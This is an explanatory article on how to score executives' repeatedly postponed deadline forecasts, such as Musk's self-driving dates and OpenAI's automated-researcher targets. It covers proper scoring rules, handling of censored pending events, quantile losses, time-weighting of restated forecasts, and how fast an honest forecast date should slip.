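# Scoring rolling deadline forecasts from AI developers and executives

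## What a rolling deadline forecast is and why it is hard to score

A rolling deadline forecast is a series of predictions by one person or organisation about the same event, in which the predicted date keeps moving later. Elon Musk, chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla, has made a well-known one. In December 2015 he forecast "complete autonomy in approximately two years", or about the end of 2017 (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). He later named 2019, 2020 and most of the years since. On 3 December 2026 he told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's driverless systems would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*), which moved the date to 2027, ten years later than in his 2015 forecast.

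Every entry in such a series is a deadline forecast, a statement that something will happen by a given date or within a given time. The stated lead time is the time between the forecast and its deadline, which was two years for Musk in 2015 and about thirteen months in 2026.

A forecast needs a date and resolution criteria, which are conditions, fixed in advance, that decide whether it came true. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for old forecasts of ten years or more for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and found some with clearer criteria than others. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked against measurements. A 1964 forecast expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use at some point between 1971 and 1991. That came true in different decades depending on whether wide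 access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Musk's 2015 forecast had firmer criteria than the headline suggested. He meant what US road-safety regulators then called level 4, a car that performs all the safety-critical driving functions and watches the road for an entire trip, and he added that it must have accidents less often than a person does. He treated legal approval separately, estimating that regulators would need about another year, and in some places five years or more. He did not specify where the car had to work. Tesla now runs a small taxi service, Robotaxi, with nobody driving in parts of several cities in Texas and Florida. Musk missed his end-of-2017 deadline either way, but the forecast came true years late if those trips count and has not come true yet if the car has to handle roads in general. The wider reading probably fits the interview better, since Musk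 spoke of software for "millions of different roads all around the world".

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should occur. One forecast is not enough to judge calibration. This makes executives hard to assess, because an executive may make only a few dozen dated statements in a career, and many of them will concern the same event.

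People still act on these dates. Tesla's shares traded in early December 2026 at nearly 196 times the earnings that analysts expected for 2027, and Ehsan argues that investors had already priced in Musk's timetable. Customers have been paying for self-driving software since 2016 based on what it would do later. Governments have to decide when to write rules, and California's motor-vehicle department published draft limits on driverless cars in the same month as Musk's two-year forecast. Other forecasters, who seldom see inside a company, treat its dates as evidence of its progress.

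Three technologies have long records of such dates. Self-driving cars offer the most outcomes to check, because some of the services that companies forecast now carry passengers. Fusion power, electricity generated by joining light atomic nuclei, has the longest history, with forecasts going back to the 1950s. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, has the vaguest target. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, as saying he would rather define his own goal for 2028 than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

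### Four things a speaker may mean by a date

A scorer first has to work out what the speaker meant by the date, because the meaning of a miss depends on it. A speaker who says "by 2028" may be giving a probability judgement, setting a target for staff, making a promise to customers or describing what is merely possible.

Musk's 99% is a probability judgement, which executives hardly ever express as a number. Ehsan describes it as a personal forecast, separate from company guidance and from any regulator's approval. Scoring formulas suit this kind of statement best. If the software does not work everywhere by the end of 2027, Musk should receive a far larger penalty than someone who said 60%, though the deadline is still open and no penalty applies yet. News reports can easily omit the number. *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026), the Austrian news agency APA's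 account of the same meeting on trend.at, reports that Musk would be "shocked" if the software did not work everywhere in 2027. That phrase gives no probability to put into a scoring formula.

OpenAI's dates are targets. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. But a columnist at The Information called the same dates, as given by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, a "very specific prediction". The difference matters for scoring because a manager can sensibly set a date that staff have only an even chance of meeting, since a comfortable date invites slack. Missing half of those targets would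 not show poor judgement by the manager, but it would be a bad result for a forecaster who had called the same dates near-certain.

Claims that a target was met need the same care. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that takes direction from people and completes clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had met the goal by its own metrics. This is a self-graded forecast, one whose maker also defines the target and declares it met. The grade may well be right, but Altman had also spoken of running these systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that AI models run on, and the September definition covers only tasks. An outsider scoring the forecast has to decide whether the hardware was part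 of the goal.

A promise to customers differs again, because somebody has already paid. Tesla sells its owners software called "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), and the present version requires a driver to supervise it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reported that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the second quarter of 2027 as the newest date for unsupervised driving in customers' own cars when asked on an October 2026 earnings call. He described owners adding their cars to Tesla's Robotaxi fleet, so a car would drive itself only where Robotaxi already operates. That is much less than what Musk had been selling buyers since 2016, a car that would take them to their destination while they slept.

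If Tesla meets the new date, the 2027 forecast, as Elluswamy framed it, will have come true, but the 2016 buyer will still not have what Musk described. A probability score does not measure that shortfall. Even if Tesla had told buyers in 2016 that the odds were 60%, and had been perfectly calibrated, a court or a customer would still want to know what the company delivered, when, and how much of the original offer it covered.

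Some forecasts say only that an outcome is possible. In October 2025, Pachocki said OpenAI believed it "possible" that deep learning systems, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, were less than a decade away from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. If 2035 passes without superintelligence, that won't prove him wrong, because it may still have been possible. But listeners take "possible" as a much stronger claim than that.

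In a typical experiment on how people use the word "possible", participants look at a chart of how long a batch of computer batteries lasted and complete the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last for ... hours". They tend to pick the longest time on the chart, which only 5 to 10% of the batteries reached, while people who hear "possible" usually take it to mean about 50%. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) reviews these studies, including one on climate change in which the same participants did both tasks. They first chose a sea-level rise with a 10% frequency as the "possible" one, then estimated its chance of happening at 50%.

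The effect seems to depend on particular words. When Juanchich and colleagues let 114 British residents choose both the probability phrase and the outcome, only 15% of the statements named an extreme value. Most people named the most frequent outcome, though they still overestimated how likely it was. Nobody in these studies was an executive talking about AI, but their review lists completion times for business projects among the subjects where speakers favour extremes. A "possible" date may therefore be the earliest the speaker expects, with perhaps a 5 or 10% chance that the event happens by then. Scoring it as though the speaker had said "probably" would be unfair, and crediting the speaker with foresight if the event happens would be too generous. The sensible course is to ask for a number and leave the statement out of the score if the speaker doesn't give one.

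One date can be several of these things at once. Elluswamy was answering shareholders about cars that customers own, and his own staff have to deliver what he described. The speaker's wording at the time ("confident", "goal", "possible") is usually the best guide to how to read a date. Scorers should settle on a reading before the deadline, because a speaker who misses it has an incentive to describe the prediction as an ambitious goal.

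### Three difficulties

Even clear forecasts seldom carry a probability. In most of the forecasting exercises that Muehlhauser examined, the forecasters gave little or no indication of how confident they were, and where they did, they used words such as "possibly" or "likely", which different people interpret very differently. Without probabilities, it is hard to score a forecaster's record. If half of a person's predictions come true, the person is perfectly calibrated if they held each one with 50% confidence, but poorly calibrated if they held each with 90% confidence. Similarly, Musk's "approximately two years" doesn't show whether he thought the end of 2017 was as likely as not, in which case one miss proves very little, or nearly certain.

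The event is also often still pending when someone wants to score the forecast. In the best-known long study of expert prediction, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts about periods of up to 25 years. When he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, as Muehlhauser notes. Company forecasts mostly cover shorter periods, but OpenAI's researcher goal runs to March 2028 and Musk's newest forecast to the end of 2027, so nobody can score either yet.

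A missed deadline shows that a forecast was too short, but not by how much. By 1 January 2018, it was clear that Musk's forecast of two years had been too short. As long as complete autonomy, on the wider reading, has not arrived, a scorer can record only a minimum for the time it will take, which is about eleven years so far. Leaving out such cases until they finish makes the average delay look smaller than it is, because it keeps only the events that came soonest.

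Restating a rolling forecast also makes it hard to score, because each new date replaces the last one and hardly anyone counts the deadline that passed. At a conference in June 2016, Musk repeated his two-year timeline. Fortune (2016) calculated that Tesla would be one year from the goal by the end of that year, which is right if the two years began in December 2015. If they began in June 2016, the deadline was mid-2018. Nobody announced a delay, because repeating a two-year lead time moves the deadline later without one. Before the end of 2017, Musk had already said that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about 2019, so his current forecast had not expired when the old deadline arrived.

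Even professional forecasters rarely check how their forecasts turned out. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range forecasting studies ever did. People who argue about whether such forecasting works therefore rely on anecdotes, citing either old predictions that look prescient or famous failures.

In October 2015, Musk said that whether one's predictions move further out or closer in from year to year is "one way to think of acceleration" in AI (Electrek, 2015). His own were moving closer at the time. In autumn 2014 he expected the technology in five or six years, in October 2015 in about three, and that December in two. Since then his predictions have mostly moved further out, which by his own measure points to slower progress than he expected. Seeing this requires a dated list of his forecasts. APA's report on the December 2026 meeting described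 Musk as making ambitious predictions that Tesla later fails to keep. That is a fair description, but a reputation doesn't show whether a forecaster is usually one year late or ten.

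## Scoring a forecast of when something will happen

A list of dated forecasts becomes a track record once a scorer applies the same formula to every entry, but some formulas give the best scores to forecasters who exaggerate. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can do no better on average than by stating what they really believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement would do worse on average.

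Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she thinks a product has a 60% chance of meeting its deadline, she can expect to score 0.52 by saying 60% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) but 0.6 by saying 100%. The rule is improper because it rewards her for claiming more certainty than she has. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that improper rules can be intuitively appealing, and they encountered the resulting problems when comparing weather forecasts.

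The Brier score, which dates from 1950, avoids the problem by squaring the error. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens by the deadline and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (p − y)². A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The same forecaster now expects a lower penalty for honestly saying 60% (0.24) than for saying 100% (0.40).

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below it, so higher is better. (Many papers flip the sign and treat it as a penalty.)

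The log score penalizes confident misses much more heavily than the Brier score does. If Musk's 99% forecast for 2027 comes true, his Brier score will be 0.0001 and his log score −0.01, while someone who said 60% will get 0.16 and −0.51. If it doesn't, Musk will get 0.98 and −4.61, and the other forecaster will get 0.36 and −0.92.

The Brier and log scores can also rank forecasters differently. Suppose one forecaster says 99% for each of ten deadlines and eight are met, while another says 50% every time. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.20 against 0.25, but the worse average log score, −0.93 against −0.69. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A scorer who chooses the rule after seeing the results can therefore sometimes choose which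 forecaster ranks first.

The log score is probably the better choice for executives who claim near-certainty, because it penalizes unjustified confidence more heavily. But a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset, so the allowed probabilities need a limit. The forecasting site Metaculus uses log scores because they are more sensitive at probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and it accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*. With that limit, the worst possible score on a yes-or-no question is about −6.9.

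### Scoring a whole range of dates

A yes-or-no score for one deadline treats a product that arrives a month late the same as one that arrives ten years late. To tell them apart, the scorer needs a forecast that spreads probability over many dates. Let f(t) be the forecast's probability density at t years, which measures how much probability the forecaster put on dates close to t. The log score is ln f(t), evaluated at the time the event actually took.

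Unlike the log score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes into account how far from the actual date the forecaster put the rest of the probability. Its formula is ∫ (F(s) − H(s))² ds, where F(s) is the forecast probability that the event has happened by time s, and H(s) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. This adds up the Brier scores for the question "has it happened yet?" at every moment, giving a penalty in years. If the forecaster names a single date and allows for no other, the CRPS is the number of years by which that date was wrong.

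The simplest forecast of this kind assumes a constant hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. Waiting times then follow an exponential distribution. If the mean wait is m years, the probability that the event has not happened after t years is e^(−t/m), and the probability density at t is that probability divided by m.

Suppose the event takes five years. A forecast of "in exactly two years" has a CRPS of 3 years, an exponential forecast with a mean of two years has 2.3 years, and one with a mean of five years has 1.2 years. The log scores of the two exponential forecasts are −3.2 and −2.6, while the exact forecast scores minus infinity. Giving an honest range worsens a forecaster's score only a little, and it protects against a log score of minus infinity.

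### Events that have not happened yet

Statisticians call an event censored if it has not happened when scoring stops. Leaving censored events out of the record gives optimistic forecasters better scores than others.

Suppose a hundred projects each have a constant hazard rate and a true mean wait of ten years, and a scorer looks at them after two years. About 18 will have finished, after slightly less than a year on average. If the scorer counts only those 18, a forecaster who gave every project a mean wait of one year gets an average log score of −0.97, while a forecaster who correctly said ten years gets a much worse score of −2.40. This method ignores the 82 unfinished projects, which are strong evidence against the one-year forecast.

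Counting pending cases as neither right nor wrong also favors optimists. A forecaster who names an early date for everything gains a point whenever something arrives and loses nothing when it doesn't. A forecaster who says "not within twenty years" is marked wrong as soon as something arrives within that time, but has to wait the full twenty years to be marked right.

If the event has not happened by the cut-off, the forecast can still be scored with the censored log score. This is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the event not happening by then, or ln(1 − F(c)), where c is the time from the forecast to the cut-off. For an exponential forecast with mean wait m, the score is −c/m. After ten years without the event, a forecaster with a mean wait of 1 year scores −10 and one with a mean wait of 20 years scores −0.5. The difference of 9.5 means that the second forecaster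 gave about 13,000 times as much probability to the event not happening in those ten years.

This does not automatically favor long dates. If the event had arrived after one year, the one-year forecaster would have scored −1 and the twenty-year forecaster about −3. The one-year forecast scores better if the event arrives within about three years and two months. In the hundred-project example, including the 82 pending projects changes the averages to −1.81 for the one-year forecast and −0.60 for the ten-year forecast, so the ten-year forecast, which is correct, scores better.

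Two papers from 2026 work out when such scores are proper. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, start from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's forecasts of when a river will pass a flood level within the next seven days. In more than 81% of the 665 forecast rounds they studied, the river did not reach even the minor flood level in that time, so excluding those rounds would have discarded most of the record.

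Under their definition, a score is locally proper if forecasters do best on average by stating their true beliefs about the period before a fixed cut-off, when the scorer knows only the event time or that the event is still pending. They show how to turn any strictly proper rule into a locally proper one. The scorer moves all the probability that the forecast puts after the cut-off to the cut-off itself, then applies the original rule. This works because the forecast and the outcome are then both censored at the same point, so the original rule's guarantee still holds.

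The method gives the "not yet" formula for the log score. For the CRPS, the scorer stops adding up Brier scores at the cut-off. After ten years without the event, the censored CRPS is 8.5 years for the forecast with a one-year mean and 0.6 years for the one with a twenty-year mean. Both scores work for a forecaster who thinks the event may never happen, because the probability of "never" counts as part of "not yet".

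Taggart and colleagues tested the scores on 10,000 simulated products, each of which fails after three stages that last three, two and one months on average. The best forecaster, which a sound score must rank first, knows how long the first two stages took and has the right distribution for the third. One rival has the same information but expects the third stage to take half as long as it does, and another expects it to take three times as long.

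Four months in, about 21% of the products had failed. When the researchers scored only those, using the ordinary CRPS, the forecaster who was systematically too early ranked first, scoring 0.24 against 0.32 for the best forecaster. The survival-CRPS, a published variant for medical data, also ranked the too-early forecaster first with a two-month cut-off. It penalizes probability placed on distant dates when an event has happened, but gives no matching reward for that probability when an event is pending, so shifting a forecast earlier can improve the score. The censored CRPS and censored log score both ranked the best forecaster first, with cut-offs of six and twelve months.

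The cut-off can still change how imperfect forecasters rank against each other. When scoring stopped at six months, the forecaster who was systematically too late had a better (lower) censored CRPS than one who knew only the first stage, 0.38 against 0.44. At twelve months the late forecaster did worse, 0.94 against 0.92. A scorer should therefore announce the cut-off in advance or report results for several cut-offs.

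*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) covers the harder case in which the cut-off varies and the scorer may not know it. In a hospital study, for example, patients leave at different times, and researchers who see a patient's event may not know when observation would otherwise have ended. The method again censors the forecast the same way as the data. Where the cut-off is unknown, it averages the score over all cut-offs that fit the observation.

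The true distribution provably gets the best average score if the scorer has the right model of the cut-offs and if, among cases with the same known characteristics, the cut-off is independent of the event time. Even then, a strictly proper score can identify the true distribution only for periods that some of the observations cover. For example, two forecasters who agree about the next two years but disagree about year five will get identical scores until the two years are over.

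Jonkers and colleagues mainly warn against scores that fill in the missing date of a pending event using the forecaster's own probabilities. Such a score would assume that a company's late product will arrive when the chief executive says it will, and then give the chief executive credit for that. They compared several of these scores with their own in four simulations, each with 1,000 cases and five competing forecasts, one of which was the true distribution.

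A log score with weights taken from each forecast ranked the true distribution second in three of the four simulations. A ranked probability score, which is like a CRPS for dates grouped into bins, ranked it second in two simulations and last in another. The simulation where it came last was designed to expose the problem. Half the events happened in a narrow interval in the middle of the period and half at the very end, and in 60% of cases observation stopped just before the middle interval. Rival forecasts that put almost all their probability on the end did well because the score filled in the pending cases with late dates. The best of them had a penalty of 4.6, against 6.3 for the true distribution.

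The researchers' own scores ranked the true distribution first in all four simulations. The older scores did too when their weights came from the true distribution, which a scorer never has. One older score, based on the pinball loss explained below, also ranked the true distribution first every time. But when the researchers deliberately used a wrong model of the cut-offs, one of their Brier scores ranked a slightly wrong forecast just ahead of the true distribution.

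Company forecasts are easier to score because the scorer knows every cut-off and doesn't need to average over unknown ones. A forecast from December 2015 scored in December 2026 has a cut-off of eleven years, and one from December 2020 has six. It is less certain that the cut-offs are independent of when the forecast event happens. If a company goes bankrupt because its technology is nowhere near ready, and the scorer stops following its forecast that day, the cut-off depends on what is being forecast. Following every forecast until the common scoring date avoids this.

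### Dates without probabilities

A scorer who has only a bare date must decide which point of an unstated distribution it represents.

A stated date can be read as a median, meaning the event is as likely to come before it as after it. The matching penalty is the absolute error, the number of years between the stated date and the real one. The date can also be read as a high quantile, such as the date by which the speaker is 90% sure the event will have happened. The matching penalty is then the pinball loss. If the speaker named x years, the event took t years and α is the quantile, the penalty is α(t − x) when the event comes late and (1 − α)(x − t) when it comes early. For a 90% date, each year late adds 0.9 to the penalty and each year early adds 0.1. For a median, both add 0.5, so the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

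Suppose a chief executive says two years, an outside analyst says ten, and the event takes five. If both dates are medians, the executive's penalty is 1.5 and the analyst's is 2.5, so the executive forecast better. If both are 90% dates, the executive's penalty is 2.7 and the analyst's is 0.5, so the analyst forecast much better. If the executive meant only that two years was possible, with perhaps a 10% chance of being met, the executive's penalty is just 0.3. The executive's score therefore depends on a probability that the executive never stated.

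Musk's December 2015 forecast of "approximately two years" shows how much the score for a pending event can depend on whether the forecaster meant a median or was 90% sure. If the car has to handle roads in general, the wait is at least eleven years so far, and the pinball loss is already 4.5 for the median reading and 8.1 for the 90% reading. The log score also requires the scorer to assume a shape for the rest of the distribution, which Musk didn't give. With a constant hazard rate, the log score is −3.8 for the median reading and −12.7 for the 90% reading. The pinball loss is safer for forecasts that give only a date because it doesn't require this assumption.

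A bare date can also be the speaker's average expected wait, which is harder to score well. Taggart and colleagues scored the means of their simulated forecasts by absolute error, and the too-early forecaster beat the best one, with an error of 0.71 against 0.73. When they used medians, the order was correct. They also prove that no scoring formula can reliably reward an honest mean while some events are pending. Two forecasts can agree on everything up to the cut-off and still have different means, because the mean depends on what happens afterwards. Quantiles that fall before the cut-off don't have this problem, and a quantile that falls after it counts as "later than the cut-off". A scorer who can question the speaker should therefore ask for the date by which the event has a 50% or 90% chance of happening, and never for the "expected" date.

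Critics can abuse the choice of reading as easily as speakers can, by treating every date as a near-certain forecast. If the speaker's words don't show whether a date was a median or a 90% forecast, a scorer can publish the result for both readings. If the ranking of two people depends on the reading, the record doesn't support ranking them.

The formulas for pending and completed events are related as follows. F, f, t, x, α and c have the same meanings as above, and d is the deadline of a yes-or-no forecast.

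| Score | Event happened after t years, before the cut-off | Event still pending at the cut-off c |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, for a deadline d (lower is better) | (F(d) − 1)² if t ≤ d, F(d)² if t > d | F(d)² if d ≤ c, no score yet if d > c |
| Log (higher is better) | ln f(t) | ln(1 − F(c)) |
| Censored CRPS (lower is better) | ∫ F(s)² ds from 0 to t, plus ∫ (1 − F(s))² ds from t to c | ∫ F(s)² ds from 0 to c |
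| Pinball, for a date x (lower is better) | α(t − x) if t ≥ x, (1 − α)(min(x, c) − t) if t < x | α(c − x) if x < c, otherwise 0 |

### Combining restated forecasts

A rolling deadline forecast produces many predicted dates for one event. Averaging the errors over all statements is the simplest way to score them, and also the easiest to exploit. If an executive announces at the start of every year that a product is two years away, and it arrives after five years, the five predicted dates are wrong by 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1 years, an average of 1.4. Repeating the correct date nine more times in the fourth year would lower the average to 0.5 without adding any new information.

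Weighting each forecast by how long it stood removes this advantage. Repeating a date leaves the average at 1.4, because the scorer counts only the executive's current forecast on each day. Time weighting also gives forecasters a reason to update promptly, which is why Metaculus averages scores over time. If a date passes and the company stops mentioning the product, the old forecast should stay in force and its error should keep growing. Otherwise, the best way to protect a record would be to say nothing.

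Averaging over time causes a less obvious problem when the event can end the scoring early. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) analyses the time-averaged Brier score that Good Judgment Open and similar sites used. Suppose a question runs for a year, and the event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks and otherwise won't happen at all. If the event happens, the question closes and the average covers only the first two weeks. If it doesn't, those weeks make up 2/52 of the average.

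A forecaster who says p for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards has an expected penalty of 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p². This is lowest at p = 0.74, so someone who believes the probability is 10% does best by saying 74%. Dividing by the planned 52 weeks, whether or not the event happens early, makes 10% the best answer again, because an early event no longer gives the first two weeks extra weight. The same method works for company forecasts if the scorer sets the length of the scoring period in advance.

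When forecasters receive their scores can also distort the dates they give. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on CSET-Foretell, who wrote that a lawsuit against a big technology company would earn him a lot of points, while the question probably couldn't resolve the other way for five years, when he wouldn't care about his score. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show mathematically that this is a general problem. If forecasters value early rewards more than late ones and receive their CRPS when the event happens, they do best by putting more probability on early dates than they really believe.

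Suppose an event is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, and the forecaster discounts future scores by about 10% a year. The forecaster's honest probability that it happens within five years is 50%, but reporting 62% maximizes their expected discounted score.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Events forecast at 25% happened 23.2% of the time when they could happen only on a set date, as with an election, and 17.1% of the time when they could happen at any point before a deadline. The gap remained after they balanced the two groups by topic and compared forecasts made by the same people.

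They attribute the gap to time preference, but people may also overestimate how soon unscheduled events happen, which would look the same in the data. In either case, forecasts of the form "by this date" are likely to be somewhat too high. Giving out scores only on fixed dates, whether or not the event has happened, removes the incentive to forecast too high, but forecasters have to wait longer for their scores. An executive who gets publicity and investment on the day of the announcement has a far stronger reason to prefer early rewards than a forecaster who earns points on a website.

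A scorer also has to compare forecasts of similar difficulty. OpenAI's October 2025 target for an automated researcher had a stated lead time of 29 months, and Musk's latest forecast has one of about 13 months. Predicting further ahead is usually harder, so a better score for Musk may only show that he had the easier task. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. The best comparison is between forecasts of the same event made at the same time. Failing that, a scorer can compare forecasts with the same lead time.

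Forecasters can also exploit this grouping by avoiding the difficult groups. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. An executive can do something similar by giving dates only for products that are nearly finished. A scorer should report how many forecasts each person made at each lead time, next to the scores.

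Grouping forecasts by the time actually left before the event is worse, because nobody knew that time when the forecasts were made. The executive always said the product was two years away. Suppose a rival said throughout that it would arrive at the end of year seven. It arrived at the end of year five, so the rival was always wrong by two years. Judged only on forecasts from the last two years before the arrival, the executive was wrong by half a year on average and looks far better. But anyone who always says "soon" will look good just before the event, whenever it comes. Hoga and Lehmann compare such effects to the forecaster's dilemma, in which people who constantly predict disasters get attention only when one happens and so seem more accurate than skilled forecasters.

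Finally, a raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline, since some events are much easier to forecast than others. For an executive's dates, the natural choice is the outside baseline, the forecast one would make without the executive's announcement. A common way to use it is the skill score, (S − R)/(B − R), where S is the forecaster's average score, R is the baseline's, and B is the score of a perfect forecast. The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who matches the baseline, and negative for one who does worse.

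The choice of baseline can make the same forecast look good or bad. In the earlier example, the event has not happened after ten years, and the forecaster with a mean wait of twenty years has a log score of −0.5. Against a baseline with a mean of five years, which scores −2, this forecaster has a skill of 0.75. Against a baseline with a mean of forty years, which scores −0.25, the skill is −1. The scorer should therefore justify the baseline before the results are in.

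Gneiting and Raftery also point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. Shading a forecast gains almost nothing over many independent forecasts, at least for the Brier version, but an executive's record is too short to rely on that. Subtracting the baseline's log score from the forecaster's keeps the rule proper, because the forecaster cannot influence the baseline. The choice of baseline then doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters. The twenty-year forecaster is 1.5 ahead of the five-year baseline and 0.25 behind the forty-year one, but the gap between this forecaster and the one who said one year is 9.5 in both cases.

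## When a moving date is reasonable and when it is not

A forecaster can reasonably announce a later date every year. Suppose an event has a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, meaning that if it hasn't happened yet, it has a 10% chance of happening in the next year. The expected wait is 1/0.1, or ten years. If a year passes without the event, the hazard rate is still 10% and the expected wait is still ten years, so the expected date moves one year later.

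The chance of an early arrival balances these delays. At the start, the expected date is the end of year 10. There is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen in the first year, which moves the expected date one year later, and a 10% chance that it happens at the end of that year, nine years ahead of the expected date. The average change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and it is zero in every later year too. Such a sequence is a martingale, meaning that the average of its next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value.

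If a forecaster expects to move her date later on average, she already believes in a later date than the one she is announcing. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests the beliefs of AI agents, states this as a requirement that a rational agent cannot predict the "direction" of its next update. That is slightly too strong, because a forecaster can know that her next revision will probably be a one-year delay and still be unable to improve her date, if a small chance of moving it nine years earlier cancels the delay on average.

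Observers easily miss those jumps because people stop waiting for an event once it has happened, so anyone who studies only pending technologies will see only delays.

Revisions should average out to zero for the expected date and for the probability of meeting a fixed deadline, but not for the median. In the example, the median is the end of year 7. It moves to year 8 after a year without the event and drops by six years if the event happens in the first year, so on average it moves 0.3 years later (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6). An honest forecaster who reports 50% dates will therefore tend to move them later. The probability for a fixed deadline is safer to track. The chance that the event happens within the first five years starts at 41%. It falls to 34% after a year without the event (nine times in ten) and rises to 100% if the event happens (one time in ten), which still averages 41%.

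### How fast an honest date slips

The slip rate is the number of years a forecast date moves later per calendar year. Musk's date for full self-driving moved ten years later between December 2015 and December 2026, a slip rate of 0.91. The same calculation works for forecasts of fusion power and AGI. If a forecaster assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an event which hasn't happened yet is always equally likely to happen in the next year, the slip rate is 1 until the event happens. Musk's 0.91 alone therefore doesn't show that his forecasts were unreasonable.

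The reasonable slip rate depends on the forecaster's beliefs. Someone who understands a project well may expect it to take ten years, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of one year. Her expected date should hardly move for the first eight years, because she thought an early finish unlikely and learns little when it doesn't happen. If the project is still unfinished as the expected date approaches and passes, the slip rate rises towards 1 but never reaches it.

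For a new technology, nobody knows the hazard rate, so the forecast date slips faster than it would if the rate were known. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on when AGI might arrive treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant chance of success, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report. Because the forecaster doesn't know that chance, each failed year is evidence that it is low. The model's number of "virtual successes" determines how quickly she moves away from her first guess.

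With two virtual successes in eleven virtual trials, she starts with a chance of 2/11, or 18%, for the first year. After five failures it is 2/16, or 12.5%, and after ten it is 2/21, or 9.5%. Her expected wait at the start is ten years, which is longer than if she knew the chance was 18% a year, because the average includes the possibility that the true chance is tiny. The expected wait grows by a year with every failure, so the slip rate is 2: the date moves one year because a year has passed and another because the technology now looks harder.

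All three forecasts start from the same expected date and are coherent. The numbers below are expected dates, in years from the start.

| Years without the event | Constant hazard of 10% | Bell curve, standard deviation of one year | Unknown hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 10.0 | 20 |
| 9 | 19 | 10.3 | 28 |
| 10 | 20 | 10.8 | 30 |
| 12 | 22 | 12.4 | 34 |

The range a forecaster gives therefore matters more than the slide in her date. With the bell curve, she should expect to wait less than five more months if nothing has happened by year 12. If she instead announces in year 10 that the project needs three more years, give or take one, she is now predicting a finish around year 13, and at the start she gave a finish that late about one chance in 740. The forecaster with the unknown hazard can move her date by six years over the same three years and stay consistent.

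Long tails also explain why a range can widen as evidence comes in. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, was asked whether another year of data should narrow its uncertainty over when AI will automate coding. It replied that the uncertainty should narrow on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could grow if the date slipped, because the probability would spread over more years in the right tail.

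### Why repeated confidence counts against a forecaster

Suppose a chief executive says every January that a product will arrive within twelve months, with probability p, and it never does. Each year, knowing that her earlier forecasts had failed, she gave another failure a probability of 1 − p, so the probability of n failures in a row under her forecasts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For five years this is 0.00001 if she said 90% each time, 0.03 if she said 50%, and 0.33 if she said 20%.

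The multiplication doesn't assume that the years were independent, so it is valid even if whatever delayed the product in one year also delayed it in the next. When the executive made her second forecast, she knew that the first had failed, and if that made another failure more likely, she should have lowered p. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) uses the same rule to split the probability of a whole series into one factor per step, each conditional on the steps before it. Medical statisticians rely on a similar argument. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid cites the log-rank test, which compares survival between groups of patients by combining correlated tables over time "as if they were independent".

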